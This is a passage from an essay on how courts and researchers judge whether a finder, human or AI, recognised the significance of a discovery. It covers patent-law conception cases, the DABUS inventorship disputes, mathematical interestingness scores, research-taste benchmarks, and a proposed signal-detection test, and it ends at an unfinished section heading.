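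The announcement credits researchers with the findings, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, credits the models. Both descriptions could be fair if the work was divided as it was for HAWK, but the companies have not explained who did what. They are understandably withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The public record shows that Anthropic and OpenAI judged what the findings meant. Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the details. They also moved up their own switch to newer forms of encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

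The government's assessments were harder to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The notices may only differ in emphasis, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. Even experts who knew the details could recognise that the findings mattered without settling how much or how soon.

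No one has published a model's view on any of this. A model may have been the first to point out that a weakness affected real systems, or may have advised its users to keep it secret. It may equally have reported the weakness as one more completed task. Both companies test what their models can do in cryptography, partly to give defenders time to act, so the testers were already looking for weaknesses when a model found one.

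In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a language model discovered a weakness with an immediate effect on the real world, and suggested that academia, government and industry should help to answer. It did not address how the model itself should react, although the model might have the result before anyone else.

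## How patent law tests whether a finder recognised an invention

For about a century, American courts have had to decide whether people who made something new also realised what they had made. Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival applied first. Rivals brought notebooks and laboratory records to court, and judges had to decide what counts as inventing. Filing dates now decide most of these disputes, but the same idea of invention still determines who can be named as an inventor.

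Courts define conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor needs a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make it without extensive research.

People usually have the idea before they make the thing. In chemistry and biology they often make the thing first, and the courts have a rule that an accidental result does not count if it was unappreciated, meaning that the person who made it did not recognise what it was. If one chemist makes a new substance without noticing and another later makes it and notices, the second chemist is the inventor.

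The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, describes an example case in *Invitrogen Corp. v. Clontech Laboratories* (2005). In 1949 and 1950 a researcher named Heard made a catalyst containing a new form of alumina, and the used catalyst was stored. A rival applied for a patent in 1952. In 1954 Heard's company X-rayed the 1949 material and found the new form in it. Heard had made the catalyst first, but he lost because he hadn't suspected that it contained anything new.

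### A second form of ampicillin

The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which heard patent appeals before the Federal Circuit existed, faced a harder case in *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974). Both sides claimed a form of the antibiotic ampicillin that contained almost no water and kept much better in storage. Norman Grant and a colleague had applied for a patent on 26 December 1962. Herbert Silvestri and David Johnson of Bristol-Myers said they had made the same substance in spring 1962, but they applied only after a company lawyer saw Grant's patent and investigated whether Bristol had made it too. The patent office's board suspected that Grant's patent had prompted the claim, and ruled against Silvestri and Johnson.

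The court asked separately whether Bristol had made the new form and whether anyone there had known it. To decide whether Bristol had made it, the court accepted an expert's later comparison of Bristol's old infrared charts with the published chart. A chart from 1962 shows what was in the sample, no matter when someone reads it. But the court noted that it would have been fair to object that the comparison came too late if Bristol had used it to show what its chemists realised in 1962.

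For that, the court relied mainly on records from the time. On 7 April 1962, a Bristol employee wrote in a log that one batch had a different crystal form, and in his notebook that its infrared bands were "much sharper than normal". Someone wrote "Second Polymorph?" on the card for another batch (a polymorph is one of several crystal forms of a substance). In July, an analyst recorded that two more batches were "Form two". In November, Bristol asked the Food and Drug Administration for regulations that would let it sell the new form, and included a description. The court found this evidence convincing beyond a reasonable doubt and ruled for Silvestri.

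Nobody at Bristol had described the substance as the patent did. The patent referred to chemically bound water, which Bristol's test couldn't distinguish from water present as an impurity. The court said this didn't matter, because Silvestri only had to recognise that he had a new form and didn't have to describe it in the patent's terms.

### What an inventor need not know

In *The Dow Chemical Company v. Astro-Valcour Inc* (2001), the supposed inventors didn't think they had invented anything. Astro-Valcour made plastic foam and wanted to replace the environmentally harmful chlorofluorocarbons it used to expand the plastic. In March 1984 it tried isobutane, following a Japanese company's patent. A Dow scientist had much the same idea that August, and Dow patented it. When Dow sued, Astro-Valcour replied that it had made the invention first. Dow pointed out that Astro-Valcour's own staff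 credited the Japanese company, and argued that people who don't believe they have invented something can't be inventors.

The court disagreed. An inventor has to appreciate "the fact of what he made", but doesn't have to know that it is patentable. Astro-Valcour's staff knew what was in the foam and that it was good. Witnesses remembered being surprised and elated by how easily they had made it. The company bought a licence to the Japanese patent eleven days after the first test, and in August an employee wrote to the Japanese company that he expected it to give Astro-Valcour an advantage over the industry. The judges concluded that the staff had immediately appreciated the foam's significance as well as its existence, which was more than the law required.

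An inventor doesn't have to know why the invention works either. In *Teva Pharma v. AstraZeneca Pharma* (2011), the trial court held that AstraZeneca had to appreciate that its drug formulation was stable, but not which ingredient made it so. The Federal Circuit upheld the ruling. An inventor can also make some mistakes. The law firm Fish & Richardson describes a dispute between Sanofi and Pfizer over a piece of DNA. Pfizer had isolated it and seen why it was important, but had misidentified 8 of its 1,143 nucleotides (the chemical units that make up DNA). The Federal Circuit still gave Pfizer priority.

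But recognition may not be enough if the idea came from someone else. In *Solvay v. Honeywell*, a company had reproduced in the United States a process that Russian researchers invented. The Federal Circuit held that this was not invention, because originality is part of conception. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *First Invented in a Foreign Country and Later Invented Again* (2010) notes that this seems to contradict the *Dow* decision, where the company had also followed a foreign invention. A similar problem arises when a language model presents a result that was in its training data. The model may describe the result correctly and explain why it is useful, but it didn't discover the result.

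### Having the data without reading it

The *Invitrogen* case was about an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The natural enzyme also destroys the RNA, so a version that copies without destroying is useful for cloning. Invitrogen made one by 27 January 1987. But in 1984 Stephen Goff and Naoko Tanese at Columbia University had produced about 100 random mutants of the gene for the enzyme, and two of these, H7 and H8, later turned out to have this property. Early tests were inconclusive because the bacteria that produced the mutant enzymes also made their own RNA-destroying enzyme. Goff sequenced H7 and H8 in 1986, but he and Tanese did not confirm what the mutants did until they finished a better test in March 1987.

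The trial court dated Goff's conception to December 1984, when the mutants were made, or at the latest to January 1986, when it believed he had sequenced them. This made 221 of Invitrogen's patent claims invalid. The Federal Circuit overturned the decision. In 1984, nobody knew whether the copying and destroying functions could be separated, and Goff testified that he hadn't been looking for such an enzyme: "There was no reason to have one in our minds." There was also no evidence that anyone in 1986 could have worked out from the sequences alone how the enzymes behaved.

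The court required Goff to have believed, before Invitrogen's date, that the mutants had the crucial property. It also required objective evidence from which other experts at the time would have reached the same conclusion. Goff said that hints in the failed tests had made him begin to suspect by late 1986 that the mutants had the property. The court did not rule out that this was early enough, but it sent the case back because the evidence was in dispute. Hahn and Strassmann were in roughly the opposite position in 1939, when they had the evidence but did not yet believe what it showed.

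A notebook entry from January 1987 shows how hindsight can mislead. A member of Goff's laboratory had added the RNA-destroying enzyme to samples of H7. Clontech, the company that Invitrogen was suing, argued that this made sense only if the laboratory already knew that H7 could not destroy RNA itself. But Goff testified that the experiment was about a different property.

The court also cited an earlier case, *Langer v. Kaufmann*, in which the losing side had X-ray photographs of its new catalyst two years before the date that mattered. No record showed that anyone had interpreted them by that date. One of the inventors found the evidence in the photographs about eleven years after it, which was too late.

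### DABUS and the claim that a machine recognised its own inventions

In 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler began applying for patents on two inventions that he credited to a program called DABUS. One was a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges make containers easier to grip and let them lock together. The other was an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in an irregular pattern to attract attention.

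Thaler claimed that DABUS had both produced these designs and recognised their novelty. In a statement that appears in the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), he said that the program had only general training, "proceeded to independently conceive of the invention" and identified it as "novel and salient". Crouch (2020) notes that he made the same argument to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). If Thaler's account is true, DABUS recognised its own invention, as Heard had failed to do with his. In an interview with Xie (2023), in *AI Inventorship*, Thaler added that he gave DABUS no prompts and that its "subjective feelings" drove it.

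In Thaler's account, one neural network, made up of many smaller ones, generates ideas when the system disturbs its internal connections. A second network, the critic, picks out ideas that differ enough from what the system already holds. Its response then changes the disturbances to encourage the most novel or valuable ideas. This is another version of the generator and sieve that Poincaré described.

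A critic of this kind could plausibly detect novelty, which is easy because most random combinations are new. It is harder to show that DABUS identified which ideas were useful. That would require knowing what else the critic rated highly and whether Thaler chose these two designs from a longer list. A high rating alone is weak evidence, as Eurisko's credit-stealing rule showed. The patent applications explain what the container and the light are for, but people usually write such explanations, so they aren't evidence of what DABUS recognised.

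No American or British court examined any of this. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit said it did not need to consider "metaphysical matters". It decided the case on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The USPTO had not disputed Thaler's account of the facts, so the judges took it as given. US inventors must also swear that they believe they are the original inventor, and Thaler had submitted this statement on DABUS's behalf. The court remarked that nothing in the record showed that an AI system can form beliefs, but it did not decide whether one could.

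The UK Supreme Court also held, in December 2023, that an inventor must be a person. Lord Kitchin emphasised that the question of whether DABUS had really created the inventions had "never been investigated". The patent office had no power to check Thaler's factual claims, and it could win the case without disputing them.

Two days after that ruling, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a related application, but attached a statement that the machine "rather than a person" had identified the novelty and salience of the invention. The High Court rejected the application in 2025 because, on Thaler's own account, the inventor was DABUS. Two months earlier, a Swiss court had held that Thaler was an inventor because he had influenced DABUS through its data and training and had recognised its output as an invention. Thaler and DABUS could both have recognised the invention, one after the other,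 but neither court had a record of who recognised what, or when.

Rulings elsewhere don't help answer this question. Germany's highest civil court accepted Thaler as the inventor because he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the applications, reports that South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but South Africa checks only an application's formalities. The European Patent Office's appeal board upheld another refusal in February 2026.

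### Current US guidance

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) replaced 2024 guidance that used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person working with AI had contributed enough. The new version drops that test when only one person worked with the AI, because an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. Examiners instead ask whether the human conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. AI systems may "generate ideas", but the guidance classes them as tools, like laboratory equipment. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, still treated this version as current in March 2026.

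The guidance is clear about who can't be an inventor, but less clear about what happens when an AI system supplies a complete solution and a person only recognises that it is good. That person has appreciated the invention, but if conception requires originality, as the court held in *Solvay*, they may not have conceived it, and the invention would then have no inventor. For plant patents, the guidance explicitly requires the inventor both to have helped create the new plant and to have appreciated that it was unique.

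The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The UK office does much the same, and its lawyer told the Supreme Court that it would not have objected if Thaler had named himself from the start. In practice, the evidence on who recognised what gets a close look only when a rival has a reason to challenge it. Grant's lawyers challenged Bristol's notebooks, but nobody in the DABUS cases had much reason to demand DABUS's logs.

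### What a scientific test can borrow

Conception is supposed to happen in the mind, but courts decide when it happened without a theory of consciousness. They look at what people wrote, told others and did, and ask how an expert at the time would have understood it. Researchers could assess AI systems using the same kind of evidence, whatever they think about machine minds.

Patent law's most useful rule here is that evidence of recognition must date from before anyone else points out the answer. If an expert establishes years later that a model's output contained something valuable, that shows only that the model produced it. Machina Mirabilis's remark about pulses of light would fail for this reason. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function would pass easily, because Claude recommended an expert review before Anthropic's mathematicians studied it.

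Corroboration is harder to apply to AI systems. Courts distrust inventors' memories because inventors have something to gain. A language model may have no such motive, but if asked afterwards whether it saw the importance of a result, it can give a convincing yes whether or not it did. Its log from the time is better evidence, especially if it records how the result differs from ordinary ones. The note about sharper infrared bands was persuasive partly because it compared the batch with normal ones.

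The legal test also requires less than recognising a discovery's significance. Courts ask whether finders knew they had something with certain distinguishing features, not whether they knew why it works or how much it matters. Bristol's records include both levels of recognition. The analyst who logged a different crystal form in April 1962 had noticed something new, and such notes could satisfy the legal test even if nobody had cared about the difference. The company's director of product development went further when he wrote to Johnson that the batches with almost no water kept well, since poor storage had been one of the main problems with the old form. By November, Bristol was trying to bring the new form to market.

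## Measuring judgement of which results are worth pursuing

A discovery program can produce thousands of new things, so it needs some way to tell which of them deserve more work. A patent court doesn't have this problem, because it only has to decide whether someone noticed that they had something new. AM used dozens of hand-written rules to choose what to pursue. Later researchers looked for simpler scores that a program could calculate for any concept or conjecture it produced.

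### Interestingness scores in HR

Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compare five mathematical discovery programs, including AM and Colton's own program, HR. HR stores each concept as a table of the objects it applies to, and makes new concepts by combining or altering old tables. One concept can lead to about 20 others, and any two can combine to form another, so HR has to choose which to build on. It scores each concept on several measures and adds up the scores, using weights that the user sets. Three of the measures are:

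- **Parsimony**, which is inversely proportional to the size of the concept's table.
- **Novelty**, which is inversely proportional to the number of times HR has seen the same categorisation, meaning the same way of sorting objects into groups.
- **Complexity**, which is inversely proportional to the number of earlier concepts that went into the new one, so simpler concepts score higher.

Suppose a program like HR works with only the numbers from 1 to 10 and has defined the six concepts below. A refactorable number is one divisible by its number of divisors. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. For simplicity, parsimony here is 1 divided by the number of entries, and novelty is 1 divided by the number of concepts with the same categorisation.

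| Concept | Examples up to 10 | Parsimony | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Odd | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Prime | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Refactorable | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Square | 1, 4, 9 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Even prime | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Even and odd numbers each lose half their novelty because both concepts sort the numbers into the same two groups. The even primes rank highest, although the set has only one member. The primes, which are central to number theory, rank equally with the refactorable numbers, which are a curiosity. The complexity measure would count against the even primes because they combine two earlier concepts, but it might not separate primes from refactorable numbers because both definitions depend on counting divisors.

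HR also scores conjectures. When two concepts have identical tables, it conjectures that they are equivalent and passes the conjecture to a theorem prover. Squares and numbers with an odd number of divisors, for example, would have identical tables. HR then measures how surprising the conjecture is by the proportion of the underlying concepts that were used to build only one of the two. If it built squares from integers and multiplication, and the other concept from integers, divisors and odd numbers, then three of the four underlying concepts were used on only one side, and the score is 3/4.

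HR found 14 interesting sequences of whole numbers that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of such sequences. Someone had defined one of them in 1990, but Colton and his co-authors believed the others were new. This is real novelty, but a sequence can be new because nobody had a reason to define it.

The scores can't detect this because they depend only on what is in the program's tables. Mathematicians often value a concept for what it later makes possible, whereas a program has to score it almost immediately. Colton and colleagues suggest that Fermat's Last Theorem might have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easier to prove. They also point out that the same fact can count for or against a concept. One program might rate the concept of even primes highly because it can conjecture that 2 is the only one, while another might reject the concept because it has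 only one example.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti had more influence on mathematics, partly because it looked for a kind of result that people already wanted. It proposed inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Many of these properties take a lot of computing to work out, so limits on their size are useful. Graffiti kept a new inequality only if it improved on all the earlier ones for at least one graph in its database. Researchers investigated its conjectures in more than 60 papers, but Fajtlowicz had helped select them. He chose the properties, removed conjectures he could easily prove, and sent promising ones to colleagues.

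More recently, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* used a language model to write and improve the scoring formulas, so people did not have to choose them. The project still needed a way to tell which formulas were good. According to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), the project judged formulas by the concepts they helped to produce rather than by what mathematicians select.

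### Do the scores match mathematicians' choices?

Gangloff compared scores for theorems with choices that mathematicians had already made in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Contributors list the main results at the top of each file, and some theorems also have names or appear on lists of important theorems. Gangloff measured features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof relative to its statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and the range of subfields those results come from. Gangloff then fitted a statistical model to set the weight of each feature.

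The model ranked theorems that contributors had listed as main results above unlisted theorems from the same subfield in 78% of pairs. Ranking by chain length alone did so in 73%. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, reached 76% given only the theorem statements, and combining its ratings with the features raised this to 81%.

So a program can learn a fair amount about which theorems mathematicians single out before anyone has used them. But a long proof may partly be a result of the theorem's importance, since people rarely write one in Lean unless they want the theorem. An AI system can write long proofs of statements nobody wants, so the same features might be misleading when used to judge its results.

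New definitions, which HR had to judge, were harder to assess. The features picked out the main definitions 61% of the time and the language model did so 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Counting how often later results used a definition worked better, at 68%, but that count isn't available when a program invents the definition. This fits Bessis's experience of writing a definition whose main value appeared only when he used it years later.

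Gangloff also asked a language model to write dull variants of 1,467 notable results, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by guessing. This small advantage did not carry over to new types of variant. A program that can tell a major theorem from a routine lemma may still be poor at finding the best version of the theorem.

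### Choosing the next experiment

Research taste includes at least three skills: choosing an efficient next experiment, predicting which ideas will succeed, and seeing the wider importance of a result already in hand. A researcher can have one of these without the others. For example, a chemist could be brilliant at improving a reaction that nobody needs. *TastyBench*, another project on research taste, similarly distinguishes choosing which problem to work on from choosing how to solve it.

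In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments once someone else has chosen the research problem. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research and kept them secret so that models could not train on them. They also published a similar task, in which the model being tested chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The aim is to train the best small language model on the chosen text, using at most 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

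The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next, but it can't write or run the experiment's code. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts worked through the same Coder, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Sharing a Coder keeps better programming from being mistaken for better choice of experiments. Another model checks the Researcher's instructions before the Coder sees them, so that the Researcher can't leave the research decisions to the Coder.

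The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach a score ÷ model's chip hours to reach the same score

If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model first reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model does worse, the comparison uses the model's final score. If the model took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert took 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

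Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing as the experts to get equally good results. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the comparison used the best attempt. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had 4 to 16 hours of paid time to read up on the field before they started. The multiplier's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its score.

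Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder.

The multiplier measures efficiency, which can improve much faster than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. The models also benefited from a clear measure of progress, the kind of external evaluation that Sutton says discovery needs. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although four tasks were too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

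None of the 540 final model submissions examined, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature. The tasks evidently reward skilful use of known methods, so this result provides little evidence about whether models can invent new ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. But this is mostly statistical significance, meaning whether an effect is real. A researcher needs to know that before asking whether the effect matters, which TasteVal does not test.

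### Predicting which ideas will work

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' errors were about halfway between the minimum that random variation allows and those of a crude guess that the score would stay the same. This is a substantial ability, but the test had no human baseline.

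Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, and it picked the better-performing idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

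On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right. A majority vote of five experts got 22, about what guessing would give. Using the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have raised the human total to 27. The system clearly beat the vote, but 45 pairs are too few to show that it was better than the best experts. Those experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

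The same study reports that models without this training did no better than chance. But the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%, so a score near 50% may reflect some ability.

Training GPT-4.1 only on the right answers produced the 77% score. Training it to write out its reasoning first produced 48%, probably because the reasoning it learned from was poor. The higher-scoring version could help a laboratory decide what to try, but it gave no reasons for its predictions, so they are weak evidence that it understood why the better ideas worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since trained much smaller models to make the same kind of prediction.

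People can be misled by ideas that seem promising too. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out ideas from either other experts or a language model, and reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing the source of each idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the results for 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, which each took roughly 100 hours to carry out. Before the experiments, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the averages fell to 4.13 and 4.78.

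The final difference was too small to show that the human ideas were better, but the AI ideas no longer had an advantage. The study therefore found weaknesses in both the model's ideas and the reviewers' ability to predict how ideas would turn out. The model was much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result may not apply to them.

These findings complicate any test that uses expert opinion as the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%. But before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. Baig and colleagues raised it by including a discussion and keeping only pairs where researchers were confident and gave the two proposals clearly different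 scores.

This is a sensible way to find cases with a reasonably clear answer, but it leaves out the hard ones. No one carried out the proposals to see whether the researchers were right. The test also mixes predicting success with judging importance, since a proposal can be good because it is likely to work or because it would matter if it did.

### Rating a result already in hand

Seeing the importance of a finished result is harder to test because there is often no later measurement that settles the matter. Google DeepMind researchers tried to make such judgements more explicit in February 2026, when they reported the results of their mathematical agent, Aletheia. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed this scale:

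| Level | Significance | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a respectable research journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Worthy of one of the five leading general journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

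Feng and colleagues, who included several mathematicians, rated the significance of their own results. They put four solutions to Erdős problems at level 0, a fifth at level 1, five research papers at level 2, and nothing at level 3 or 4. A separate scale records how much of the work the AI did. The modest ratings are reassuring, but independent experts would be better judges. AI has also improved since then. By July, Epoch AI was citing the unit-distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

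In Epoch AI's tiers for unsolved problems, a "major advance" is a result that a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note of. A "breakthrough" would interest a typical mathematician in any field. Because the ratings come before the solutions, people can later check whether mathematicians reacted as expected. But Thomas Bloom, one of the editors, warns that the members of Epoch AI's editorial board have widely differing tastes, so even a perfect judge could not agree with all of them.

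Significance also depends on what someone is trying to do. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026) defines its levels relative to a declared research programme, so a result reaches one of the higher levels by removing an obstacle the researchers named in advance. This makes the rating easier to check, but it can't measure the importance of a result outside the programme.

Aletheia's work on Erdős's problems gives some evidence about whether it could tell an important answer from an empty one. Feng and colleagues gave it 700 problems listed as open, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of its answers. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 relied on readings that often made the problem trivial. Aletheia's own checking process accepted these answers, whereas a mathematician who found a one-line answer to a famous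 old problem would suspect that something was wrong with the question.

Models can sometimes suggest worthwhile directions when asked. After Aletheia solved an Erdős problem, mathematicians extended the result and asked Gemini 3 Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed one, which they developed, proved and published in a research paper. But the mathematicians had already decided that the result was worth generalising, and they told the model what kind of suggestion they wanted.

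Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, thinks models still lack a sense of why a problem is worth working on. He says in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) that people solve a problem as part of a larger programme, while "these models don't have broader agendas". He knows the models well, but this is his impression, not a measurement.

AI systems have begun to rate finished mathematics. For *What the Machine Invented* (2026), AI readers picked out new mathematical methods in OpenAI's October results and graded them from incremental to new. A later review checked theorem statements and some of the arguments but did not repeat every literature search. These grades measure novelty, and HR's sequences show how much novelty can differ from importance.

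Researchers could have a model rate results on the Aletheia scale and compare its ratings with experts'. They would give the model the theorems and proofs without names, publication details or comments, and record its ratings before showing it anyone else's. Counting matching levels would be misleading, because half of the ten Aletheia results are at level 2, and a model that rated everything 2 would get half right without judging anything.

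A better score would count how often the model put two results in the right order. The ten results form 45 pairs, of which 29 have different levels. A model that rated everything 2 would order none of these 29 correctly, while random ordering would get about half right. Independent mathematicians should rate the results separately, because their agreement with one another would show how much agreement a model could reasonably reach. The test would also need many more results, including some at levels 3 and 4, and all of them should be recent enough that the model could not have read what people thought of them.

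## Building a test of recognising significance

Ranking finished theorems takes judgement, but someone has to ask for the ranking. Röntgen recognised that the glow on his screen was important without being asked. To test whether an AI system recognises significance, researchers would have to see what it does with an important result when nobody has suggested that there is anything to find. No one seems to have published such a test, although most of the parts exist. The design proposed here combines them in a new way and has not been tried.

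### Planting results in routine work

The basic idea is to give a model a long, routine job in which it will come across both important and trivial results. The trivial results must be as surprising and as hard to obtain as the important ones. Otherwise a model could do well by flagging whatever it didn't expect, and many unexpected laboratory readings come from something like a dirty test tube.

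Suppose the model works in a simulated world with invented laws, like those in ARIA's experiments. It has to measure the melting points of 300 invented substances and report them in a table. Substance 41 melts 30 degrees below the expected temperature under a bright lamp. In this world, light weakens a bond that most substances share, so the model's records already contain three unexplained readings from unrelated experiments done near a lamp. Substance 112 also melts 30 degrees below the expected temperature, but only after slow cooling, and the records show that slow cooling affects nothing else. The two readings are equally odd, but someone who remembered the rest of the records would see that only the lamp effect is worth pursuing.

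A full test would go like this:

1. Before any run, the designers write down which other questions about the simulated world each planted result would help to answer. An important result helps with many of them and a trivial one with none.
2. They pair each important result with a trivial one. To match surprise, they have a separate model predict both readings and compare its errors. To match difficulty, they count the experiments it takes to obtain each result.
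3. They give the same records to human scientists, to check that it is possible to tell the two apart and to see how well people do.
4. The model gets ordinary instructions and a limited number of experiments, so that following up an odd reading leaves fewer for the table. Each run contains only one or two planted results, since forty oddities in one job would look suspicious.
5. The testers log everything the model writes and does, and nobody mentions importance until the run is over.

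Graders who don't know which results are important then check whether the model flagged each result, whether it said what the result bears on, and whether its plans changed. A remark that a reading "may have important implications" earns credit only for flagging, because it would fit any result. A remark that lamps might explain the three odd readings earns credit for flagging them and for saying what they bear on. A model that noted only that substance 41 behaved differently would fail this test, though it would probably satisfy a patent court, which asks whether finders knew what they had.

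Changes of plan are the hardest part to score, because the model might have been about to do the same thing anyway. Testers can check this with an AI system, though not with a human subject, by copying the run just before the planted result appears. They give some copies the lamp reading and others the cooling reading, then compare what the copies do next. If the copies with the lamp reading start putting other substances under the lamp, while those with the cooling reading go back to the table, the lamp reading caused the change. Each reading has to be given to several copies, because a model doesn't always act the same way twice.

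### Good judgement or frequent flagging?

A model that flagged everything would catch every important result, so a count of correct flags is not enough. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise, has a standard way round this. Call the share of important results that the model flags its hit rate, *H*, and the share of trivial results that it flags its false-alarm rate, *F*. Its sensitivity, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is

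*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion *p* of the curve to its left. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

The formula assumes that each result gives the model some impression of importance, strong or weak, and that the model flags the result when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions from important results and from trivial ones form two bell curves of equal width, *d*′ is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold makes the model flag more results of both kinds but doesn't change *d*′. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart has a *d*′ of 0, however often it flags results.

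Designers can also plant results from real science, which makes the work more realistic but lets the model draw on what it has read. Suppose a model comes across 20 important and 20 trivial results of this kind, and flags 16 of the important ones and 6 of the trivial ones. Then

*d*′ = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.30) = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37

Next, the designers replace the famous names in the material with neutral labels and run the test again on a fresh copy of the model. It still flags 6 trivial results, but only 11 important ones:

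*d*′ = *z*(0.55) − *z*(0.30) = 0.126 − (−0.524) = 0.65

Given one important and one trivial result, a model with a *d*′ of 1.37 would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. With a *d*′ of 0.65, it would do so about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the names cut the model's sensitivity by more than half, which suggests that it was relying heavily on fame.

Two more invented models show why the false alarms matter:

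| Model | Important results flagged | Trivial results flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.37 |
| Original, with names hidden | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.65 |
| Cautious | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.28 |
| Eager | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.03 |

The eager model flags more of the important results than the cautious model but is worse at telling them from trivial ones. A laboratory might still prefer the eager model if false alarms take little effort to check, so the testers should publish the hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as *d*′.

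Twenty results of each kind are far too few for a real test. The 95% confidence interval for the original model's *d*′ runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, and the drop to 0.65 could be due to chance. The designers would need roughly 110 important and 110 trivial results in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. Making that many matched pairs would probably be the most expensive part of the project.

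### Ways to pass without recognising anything

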